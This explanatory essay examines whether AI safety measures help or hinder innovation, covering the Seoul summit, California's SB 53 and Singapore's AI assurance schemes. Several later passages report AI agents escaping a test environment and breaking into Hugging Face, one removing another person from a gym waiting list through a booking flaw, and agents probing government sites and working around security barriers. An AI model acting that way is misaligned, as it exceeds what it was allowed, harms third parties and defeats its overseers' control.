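# The claim that AI safety enables innovation

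## What the claim says and where it comes from

The claim is that AI safety measures help AI innovation rather than slow it, mainly because people are more willing to use technology they trust. Officials in Britain, South Korea, Singapore and California have all made versions of this claim, some much weaker than others.

A safety measure is any step a company takes, by choice or because a law requires it, to reduce harm from AI, such as testing a model before release, publishing a safety plan, reporting accidents to a regulator, or delaying a launch by a few months. Innovation is the development of new AI systems and products. Adoption is the use of AI by people, firms and public bodies, and it can rise or fall without any change in what laboratories are building. Politicians tend to use "innovation" to mean both. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety,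 Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), agreed by ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union, includes support for "the adoption of AI in key industrial sectors" under the heading of innovation.

A single safety measure can slow innovation while increasing adoption, so whether it helps depends on which of the two is measured. Suppose a developer spends three extra months testing a model for use in hospitals. The extra testing delays the release, but hospitals that would have refused an untested model may now buy this one.

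The claim also has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version, the compatibility claim, is that a society can have both safety measures and a thriving AI industry. The strong version, the enabling claim, is that safety measures produce more innovation or adoption than there would be without them. A speaker can switch between them within a sentence, but they need very different evidence. One place with safety rules and a booming AI industry is enough to establish the compatibility claim. The same example is weak evidence for the enabling claim, because the industry might have grown faster without the rules. Ruling that out requires an estimate of what would have happened without them.

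Neither version of the claim settles whether safety or innovation should take priority when they conflict. A minister may sincerely believe that safety measures speed up adoption overall, but that belief won't help them decide what to do if a finished model is found, a week before launch, to give useful help with biological weapons.

### The Seoul summit

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, and widened the agenda from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". In *The AI Seoul Summit*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and thought it had some merit. An agenda with three goals needs a phrase to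 link them, but that phrase is not necessarily a finding about how the goals affect one another.

On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the text that the UK Government published as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which describes safety and innovation as "inter-related goals". Goals can be interrelated because they support each other or because they conflict, so the signatories committed themselves to very little. They gave no rule for handling conflicts. The "virtuous cycle" they mentioned was between human creativity and the development and use of AI, and did not include safety.

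The same leaders went further in an annex, which the UK Government released as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They affirmed that safety is "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". This causal language sounds like the enabling claim, but if "responsible" innovation just means innovation with proper attention to safety, the sentence is true by definition and would stay true even if safety measures halved the number of new AI products.

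British ministers were blunter. In the UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, a press release from the first day of the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that "to get the upside we must ensure it's safe". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that AI's full potential "can only be unlocked if we are able to grip the risks". The Jersey Evening Post's *Managing AI risks is 'profound responsibility', Sunak will tell world leaders*, a preview of Sunak's address, reported that he was expected to go further and say that "safe AI is innovative AI". Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, took a similar position in a video message. *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* (2024), a summary from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, reports his argument that making the most of AI's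 "innovative opportunities" urgently required international governance to reduce the risks.

Sunak, Donelan and Kishida all said that getting the benefits of AI depends on safety, which is a stronger claim than saying that the two can coexist. They were vague about what those benefits are. "Upside" and "potential" could mean new products, wider use of existing ones, or the benefits of AI minus its harms. On the last reading, Sunak could be right even if safety measures slowed both innovation and adoption, since people may be better off with a technology that develops slowly and causes no disaster than with one that develops faster and does. That is a good argument for safety, but it gives no reason to expect more innovation.

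The Korean hosts were less committal. Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, justified safety and innovation separately. In the foreign ministry's unofficial translation, he said governments must ensure safety "to minimize potential negative impacts of AI" and to protect society and democracy, and must innovate "through free and open research and development" to release AI's potential. He said South Korea would pursue safety, innovation and inclusivity "in a harmonious manner". This presents the three goals as compatible, but Yoon never said that safety produces innovation.

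Yoon and Sunak's joint article, written the day before the summit, points the other way, if anything. The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit* reported that the two leaders thought governments could promote innovation by investing in computing infrastructure, strengthening research, and "refraining from excessive regulation on startups". Safety came afterwards as a separate principle, under which companies would evaluate and respond to risks. The advice about startups only makes sense if regulation can hinder innovation. Yoon and Sunak didn't say they meant safety rules, but they didn't exempt them either.

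Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, closed the ministers' session with a statement that appears in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Lee hoped to keep AI's dangers and side effects small "while creating more opportunities and benefits". This wording pairs two aims but leaves open whether one helps the other. Similarly, the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, listed innovation, safety and inclusivity as "three common priorities" in *Opening Remarks* to a parallel forum (Cho, 2024).

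Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security, came closer to the enabling claim than any other Korean official. Before the summit, Wang told reporters that the leaders would probably describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as three vital ingredients for realizing AI's full potential, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). The leaders then adopted the vaguer phrase "inter-related goals". Even in Wang's forecast, safety and innovation each contribute to AI's potential, which doesn't imply that safety enables innovation.

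### California: one veto, one signature

California governor Gavin Newsom has vetoed one safety bill for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and signed another. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

The earlier bill, SB 1047, had both safety and innovation in its name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed to be able to switch those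 models off.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but most of the message is about whether the bill would have protected anyone. Newsom argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became equally dangerous or worse. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. So in 2024 the governor already accepted the compatibility claim in general,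 but denied that this bill was a way to have both safety and innovation.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener drew on their recommendations in writing SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect at the start of 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than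 $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

Developers must publish a transparency report with every new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

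SB 53 requires a company to disclose what it does about catastrophic risk and then to do it, but doesn't set a level of safety that a model has to reach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a "very light-touch approach" with no particular standards for the disclosures.

The act also creates a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The consortium must deliver a framework for the cluster by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve, and even that depends on the state providing the money. Wiener's press release, the California State Senate's *Governor Newsom Signs Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Law* (2025), presented CalCompute as "an industrial policy for AI". The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence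 industry* (2025) likewise separated it from the safety duties, listing the published frameworks under "Transparency", the incident reports under "Safety", and only CalCompute under "Innovation". A legislator who believed only the compatibility claim would write a law like this, with rules in one part and help for research in another.

Newsom's words fit that reading. In the same release, he said California has proven that it can regulate "while also ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive", and that SB 53 "strikes that balance". Wiener spoke of a duty to "support that innovation while putting in place commonsense guardrails". In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, a letter to the state senate, Newsom (2025) again wrote of the need to "balance innovation with public safety". People balance things that pull against each other, so there would be nothing to balance if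 safety measures reliably produced innovation.

(The release also notes that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Newsom gave the same figure in the veto message a year earlier, so it can hardly be evidence of what SB 53 does.)

The Californian record contains one part of the enabling claim, the part about trust. Newsom said that the law "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves". Legislators included in the act a finding that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". An argument that safety enables innovation could start with trust, but it would also have to claim that people who trust AI use more of it and that wider use leads to more new systems. Neither Newsom nor the legislators made those claims.

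### Which version each speaker holds

| Speaker | Version of the claim | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, Donelan and Kishida at Seoul | Enabling | Whether the gain is new systems, wider use or fewer disasters |
| Leaders in the Seoul annex on safety science | Enabling, on a generous reading | Whether "responsible" makes it true by definition |
| Leaders in the Seoul Declaration | Compatibility at most | How the goals are "inter-related" |
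| Yoon, Lee and Cho at Seoul | Compatibility | Whether safety does anything for innovation |
| Newsom and Wiener on SB 53 | Compatibility, plus a claim about public trust | Whether trust leads to adoption or innovation |
| Newsom on SB 1047 | Compatibility in general, but not for this bill | How much innovation the bill would have cost |

Nobody at Seoul said which goal should give way if they conflicted. California's legislators had to decide because they had a bill to pass. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they met opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed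 the bill, while Anthropic, one of the developers it would bind, supported it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Sneha Revanur, whose youth-led group Encode had campaigned for the bill, as saying afterwards that California had shown "it's possible to lead on AI safety without stifling progress". That may be true, but the legislators did it by cutting back the bill's safety measures.

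## How safety measures are supposed to speed innovation

The officials in Seoul and Sacramento said little about how a safety measure would increase innovation. Singapore's government has said much more, mostly through Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), she told AI safety researchers that safety in Singapore is "not viewed as a brake on innovation" but as a vital part of what the country offers. She added that safety and innovation are "becoming mutually reinforcing".

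In her speeches and interviews, Teo has given four reasons why AI safety would enable innovation, each of which depends on a different assumption. Organisations use AI in important work only when they are confident in it. A bad accident can put people off AI in general. With clear rules, companies know what to aim for. Credible tests let buyers tell good systems from bad ones.

### Confidence

Testing can persuade a hospital to buy an AI system that it would otherwise have refused. The sale increases adoption, but it leads to innovation only if the developer spends some of the extra revenue on new systems.

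Supporters usually explain only why safety measures would make customers willing to buy AI. In the May speech, Teo said that Singapore wants businesses, public agencies and citizens to build AI deeply into important systems, but that they must first be confident that those systems are reliable, secure and properly governed. In September 2026, she compared AI to civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Thousands of standards cover how companies build and service aircraft and run airports. Without them, Teo said, neither passengers nor crew would board, and the industry would never have grown.

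The comparison works well for some uses of AI and poorly for others. Passengers and crew die in plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to care about safety. When a bank uses AI to approve loans, a biased system mostly hurts the applicants, who didn't choose it. In *Minister Josephine Teo Panel Discussion at AI Action Summit* (2025), from her ministry, MDDI, Teo herself asked how a bank's customer could be sure that the system wasn't biased against them. The bank might be confident in a system that was. The need for buyers' confidence gives developers a reason to fix faults that hurt buyers, but much less reason to fix faults that only hurt other people.

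The argument also assumes that buyers hold back because they doubt the system's reliability. If the hospital can't afford the system, or its doctors find it useless, more testing won't lead the hospital to buy it and may raise the price.

Some executives say that such doubts hold them back. In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, described a year of meetings with executives and officials. They wanted assurances of "controllability", meaning that a system is reliable, secure, confidential and safe, so that they could reassure their boards, regulators and clients. They thought that controllability, along with affordability and accountability, would remove barriers to using AI. Comments at a think tank's events are weaker evidence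 than buying decisions. Nguyen also wrote that businesses keep exploring freely downloadable models, mostly Chinese, for high-stakes decisions, so at least some organisations don't seem to be waiting for assurances.

### Backlash

In a July 2025 interview, published by MDDI as *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, Teo said she didn't want to restrict AI's growth too much. But she said that if AI causes harm and people become wary of its spread to more uses, it is "much harder to recover from that sort of loss of momentum".

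Proponents worry that an accident with one AI product will put people off others. A chatbot that gives someone lethal medical advice could make it harder to sell AI software that schedules buses. On this view, a safety measure that delays one medical product may protect the market for many other AI products.

This is also an argument for compulsory measures, though Teo didn't use it that way in the interview. A careless developer bears only part of the cost of a backlash, because its rivals lose customers too. Each developer therefore has a reason to spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole.

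The argument works only if the safety measure prevents accidents that would have frightened many people, and many accidents would not. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reported several recent examples from Ng Cher Pong, chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's infocomm regulator. In one, an AI agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. An incident like this would probably not lead a hospital to cancel its AI contracts.

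Other incidents in 2026 were far more serious. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported break-ins by their own agents. According to Lee, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development by mid-September. This threat to momentum came from developers worried about frontier AI rather than from customers refusing to buy.

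### Clear rules

Teo also said in the 2025 interview that AI governance and AI innovation are "not necessarily at odds with each other", because good governance gives developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI to use) "markers" to work with. A company that doesn't know what a regulator will object to may hold back a product that would have been fine, or launch one that it later has to withdraw. If it knows the rules, it can design for them from the start. This argument applies as directly to developing AI as to using it.

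Strictly speaking, though, this is an argument for clear rules rather than for safety. A law that let companies release anything they liked would also be clear. Supporters can reply that everyone would expect such a law to be repealed after the first disaster, so companies couldn't plan around it.

Singapore's main guides are the Model AI Governance Frameworks, a series IMDA began in 2020. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) introduced a version for AI agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf, such as making a payment. Under this version, organisations should choose suitable tasks for an agent, limit the tools and data it can reach, and decide which actions need a person's approval. They should also test the agent, restrict it to approved services, and inform and train its users. IMDA added case studies and new advice in May 2026, including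 on systems with several agents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

A company that follows all this advice still can't be sure of its legal position. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* pointed out that the framework is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger, replying in writing that uses and safeguards were still evolving. In July another member, Alex Yeo, asked what thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk use. MDDI (2026) replied that this depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It added that sector-specific guidelines "may not be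 for compliance at the outset". By October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

Singapore passes binding laws against specific harms, such as manipulated videos of election candidates, but is cautious about broader rules. Teo (2026) explained why in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, warning that badly targeted requirements could slow innovation and leave citizens thinking the government had protected them when it hadn't. Newsom made much the same objection to SB 1047. But companies have a harder time planning around guidance that may change or become law than around a settled rule.

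### Assurance

Sellers of AI usually know more about their systems than buyers do. If buyers can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, they will pay only what the average system is worth to them. If that doesn't cover costs, even the makers of safe systems can't sell. Assurance means testing, auditing or certification that lets an outsider judge whether a system is safe and reliable. In the February remarks, Teo used the example of an IKEA sofa. Parents don't have to devise a safety test for it, because IKEA promises that it has survived perhaps 25,000 jumps.

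For this to work with AI, the test has to measure what buyers care about, and buyers have to see the result and trust whoever produced it. Singapore has worked on the tests and the testers for several years but has done less to show buyers the results.

Singapore began with tools that let companies test their own AI systems. In 2022, IMDA and the country's data protection commission launched AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit for assessing systems against international principles, according to Stephenson Harwood, a law firm. A sister project, Moonshot, covers generative AI. But a company's tests of its own systems may not convince many buyers.

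The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025. The firms tested finished applications in banking, healthcare and eight other industries, rather than the underlying models. The foundation reasoned that a hospital can tolerate far fewer made-up facts than a staff help desk, even if both run on the same model.

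*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, found that participants rarely used standard sets of test questions, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. Most used test data specific to the application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual situations. They relied mainly on human reviewers and other AI models to grade the results. The models are faster but need people to check them.

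Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, a testing firm, told the AI Verify Foundation that the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them. In the foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity", especially for organisations without large budgets, and Yifan Jia of AIDX called for standards that would make results from different testers comparable. A buyer learns little from a test if another tester could reach a different verdict on the same system. Singapore has since proposed an international standard to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to the government agency Enterprise Singapore.

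The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Testing takes up to three months and ends in a public case study. Participants don't receive regulatory approval, and the test results stay confidential to the tester and the organisation that built or uses the application, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*. The results can help a bank decide whether its own chatbot is ready to launch, but they don't help a customer choose between two chatbots unless the companies share them.

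Teo said in the May speech that organisations that want a test naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?", and the AI Verify Foundation now accredits testing firms. It announced the first five on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation examines a firm's technical competence, track record and finances, charges no fee, and makes firms reapply after 12 months. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to the system. An accredited firm also can't necessarily test every kind of AI, because the foundation recognises each firm for specific skills, as Ng explained in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

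(A Resaro employee had called for accreditation during the pilot. Testing firms gain when more organisations feel they need a test, though they may still be right that organisations need one.)

### Why the claim suits Singapore

Most of these measures are voluntary, and most are meant to increase adoption. Ng said in October that the ultimate objective was "to help organisations adopt AI with greater confidence". Teo told Siew that Singapore wanted "more widespread AI adoption in the economy" (Siew, 2026, *Moving fast with AI is only good if it's in the right direction*).

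Singapore doesn't build the leading models. It has developed SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asian languages, but Teo said in the May speech that the country can't outspend the biggest spenders and may never control the frontier. She has compared its position to that of an air hub, which doesn't own Boeing or Airbus but still has to care how safely they build their planes.

The claim that safety enables innovation is therefore easier to make in Singapore than in California. If a safety measure delays a frontier model by three months, most of the lost revenue would have gone to a company outside Singapore. Singapore goes without the model for those three months but gains any extra confidence the delay creates.

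Teo does expect some development to follow. She argued in May that companies deciding where to put an AI research centre should consider whether the place is stable, trusted and well governed. OpenAI and Nvidia have both agreed to set up labs in Singapore. But a lab that would otherwise have opened in Sydney adds to innovation in Singapore without necessarily increasing it worldwide.

### When a test pays for itself

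Whether assurance increases adoption depends partly on what systems are worth and what they cost. In an invented example, a safe system is worth $100,000 to a buyer, and an unsafe one costs the buyer $60,000. Supplying a system costs the seller $40,000, but only if it sells. Without a test, neither the buyer nor the seller can tell which systems are safe.

Suppose half of the AI systems on sale are safe and worth 100 each to a buyer, and the other half are unsafe and lose the buyer 60 each. An untested system is then worth 20 to a buyer on average (half of 100, minus half of 60). No seller will accept 20 for something that costs 40 to supply, so even the safe systems go unsold.

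Now suppose a perfect test is available for 10 per system. Half the systems pass, and each of those creates a gain of 60, because it is worth 100 and costs 40 to supply. The average gain is 30 per system offered, or 20 after paying for the test, where before there was no market. If the test cost 35 instead, that would exceed the average gain of 30, and sales would stop again.

The result changes if 95% of systems are safe. An untested system is now worth 92 to a buyer, so systems sell without a test, for a gain of 52. With the test at 10, the gain falls to 47 (95% of 60, minus 10). The test still catches every unsafe system, but there are too few of them to justify testing every system. Sellers would skip a voluntary test, and a law that required it would cost buyers and sellers 5 per system. At a price of 10, the test costs more than it saves once more than 90% of systems are safe.

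The test's accuracy also matters. In the earlier case, where half the systems are safe and the test costs 10, each unsafe system the test misses wastes 100, which is the buyer's loss of 60 plus the 40 spent on supplying it. If the test misses two in five unsafe systems, the whole gain of 20 disappears.

All these figures leave out harm to anyone but the buyer. In the 95% case, the compulsory test would be worth having if each unsafe system also did more than 100 of damage to other people, though it would still reduce the industry's business.

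The same testing requirement can enable adoption in one market and hinder it in another, depending on how much the test costs, how accurate it is and how common bad systems are. Participants in Singapore's sandbox report how much effort testing took, which gives some indication of the cost. But they don't have to publish their test results, so outsiders can't use the case studies to work out how common bad systems are.

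## Objections from both sides

Critics of the claim that AI safety enables innovation agree on very little. Some think safety rules slow useful technology. Others think some safety measures have to slow AI but shouldn't be rejected for that reason. Some legal scholars worry that governments will reassure people about AI without making it any safer.

### Rules and risk-taking

US Vice President JD Vance argued against safety rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, saying the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". According to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, he compared AI to the steam engine and warned that the new industrial revolution would never happen "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary". A company that expects trouble over a bad product will try fewer things,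 including some that would have been good. Regulators can easily overlook this loss because nobody can point to products that were never made.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave the usual reply at the same summit, that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe". But public confidence mostly affects whether people use AI, and Vance was talking about the people who build it. They could both be right if European rules led more Europeans to use AI and fewer European companies to develop it. Von der Leyen conceded part of Vance's point by promising to cut red tape.

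A better reply is that a rule can only deter the companies it covers. SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for large developers, so a two-person startup has little to fear from it directly. But the startup could still suffer if the law delayed a frontier model it wanted to build on. Vance's argument is strongest against broad rules that small companies can't afford to follow.

### Competition with China

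On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier AI. Several of his main rivals agreed, but President Donald Trump did not. He told reporters the next day that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. Later that month, after several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

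Trump mostly asserted that the lead matters, but a serious argument supports the claim. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the world gets the same dangerous systems a little later, and the US government has less influence over them. The slowdown would then reduce innovation without improving safety much.

Amodei accepts part of this, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He argues that the United States can use some of its lead for safety while export controls on chips keep China from catching up. If American developers are a year ahead, a three-month delay still leaves them nine months ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, agrees and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second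 Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

This works only while the lead is longer than the total delay. It also depends on American developers acting as one team, when each may be only weeks ahead of the next. A company that slows down alone could lose its place to a domestic rival long before China catches up with either. That is why Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety.

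Amodei also wants coordination with China, which would weaken the objection if it worked. According to Condon, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers. But by 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

Even if Trump is right about frontier development, his argument has little bearing on most of the measures Singapore favours. For example, a bank that spends two months testing a chatbot built on an existing model doesn't give China an advantage in frontier development.

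### Safety without slowing down

Daniel Castro also opposes a slowdown, but he is much more favorable to safety work than Vance was in his speech. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published on 16 September 2026, he supports tests for dangerous capabilities, better containment of models, stronger cybersecurity, monitoring, and research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them).

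Castro gives two main reasons not to slow AI development. He thinks the evidence for extinction is weak, because it would take a long chain of events. An AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape human control, and then overcome every remaining obstacle. Researchers have demonstrated pieces of this chain in controlled settings, but he sees little evidence that the whole chain will occur in the real world. He also argues that a slowdown would delay better safety tools, since more capable AI could help make them, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities or testing safeguards.

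The July break-in at Hugging Face counts against the first argument, because it showed at least one link in the chain happening in the real world. It was still a long way from extinction, and Castro is right that nobody can calculate the probability of the full chain from past cases. But harm short of extinction could also justify a slowdown. Amodei's example was a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet within six to 12 months and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

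The second argument depends on what is holding safety research back. Better models will help if researchers lack good enough tools, but if they lack time, getting those models sooner will make things worse. Amodei thinks they lack time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, researchers already have more to study than they can get through before the next model arrives. Castro could reply that the next model might do this work for them, though they would then have to trust a model they hadn't yet studied.

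Castro and Amodei agree on more than their titles suggest. Amodei's plan starts with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access who check a company's safety practices and report incidents. This is a form of testing and monitoring, which Castro supports in general. They disagree about limiting the speed of progress. A person can believe that safety and innovation hardly ever conflict if they count only testing and monitoring as safety measures, but not if they also count delaying a model.

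Trump's position depends on the same distinction. People who oppose a slowdown can easily say that safety enables innovation if by safety they mean audits. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed a one-page voluntary accord with "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sat beside Trump and said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Two weeks earlier Huang had dismissed AI risks as overblown.

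### Who gains from safety rules?

In Paris, Vance also said that when a huge established company calls for safety regulation, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A large developer can pay for lawyers, audits and safety staff more easily than a new rival can, so it may gain more from an expensive rule than it spends on complying.

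According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Amodei's proposal looked to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, like an attempt to lock in an early lead. Sacks said he would support any company that chose to slow down on its own, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

The suspicion is reasonable, because if every developer slows by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei even promised that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar worry from the opposite political direction, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf thinks an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, so he objects to letting the industry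 police itself.

The details of what Amodei asked for count against the charge. A company that wanted rules for its own protection would probably also want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. Amodei rejects both in passages that Mowshowitz quotes. He writes that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't shield a company from liability.

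Trump's attack on the companies is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because the same rules can't both bankrupt Anthropic and protect its lead. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

A rule can benefit a large company and the public at once, so its supporters' motives don't settle whether it is a good rule. Those motives are still a reason to read the details closely, especially who has to comply and what it costs them.

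### When safety has to slow AI

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that every new technology presents "a dilemma between innovation and safety", and that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation. He wanted binding rules anyway, and he didn't defend safety on the ground that it produces innovation. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

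Like Teo, Amodei compares AI to aviation, but while she stressed that standards helped the industry grow, he stresses that a regulator can ground an unsafe plane, whatever the effect on the industry.

He is much less keen on caution for technologies that AI helps create, such as new drugs. He worries more that regulators will approve good products too slowly than that they will miss dangers.

By September Amodei had concluded that testing wasn't enough. He said AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI faster, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown him what a large group of misaligned agents would do, and he thought more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe.

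Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law hinders this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", but companies would take long enough to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it.

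Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the call, though Altman had said in Paris that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Employees at AI laboratories had supported the idea too. According to Stanciuc, 1,134 of them signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to pace development.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence is a large part of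 what customers want from an agent, but it also makes an agent look for ways around security barriers, so the same trait was both a commercial improvement and a safety problem.

Anyone who defends AI safety only because it helps innovation has no reason to support a test that reduces innovation. Their argument can justify safety measures that are cheap or profitable, but companies need the least persuading to adopt those. It fails for expensive measures, which may well include the most important ones.

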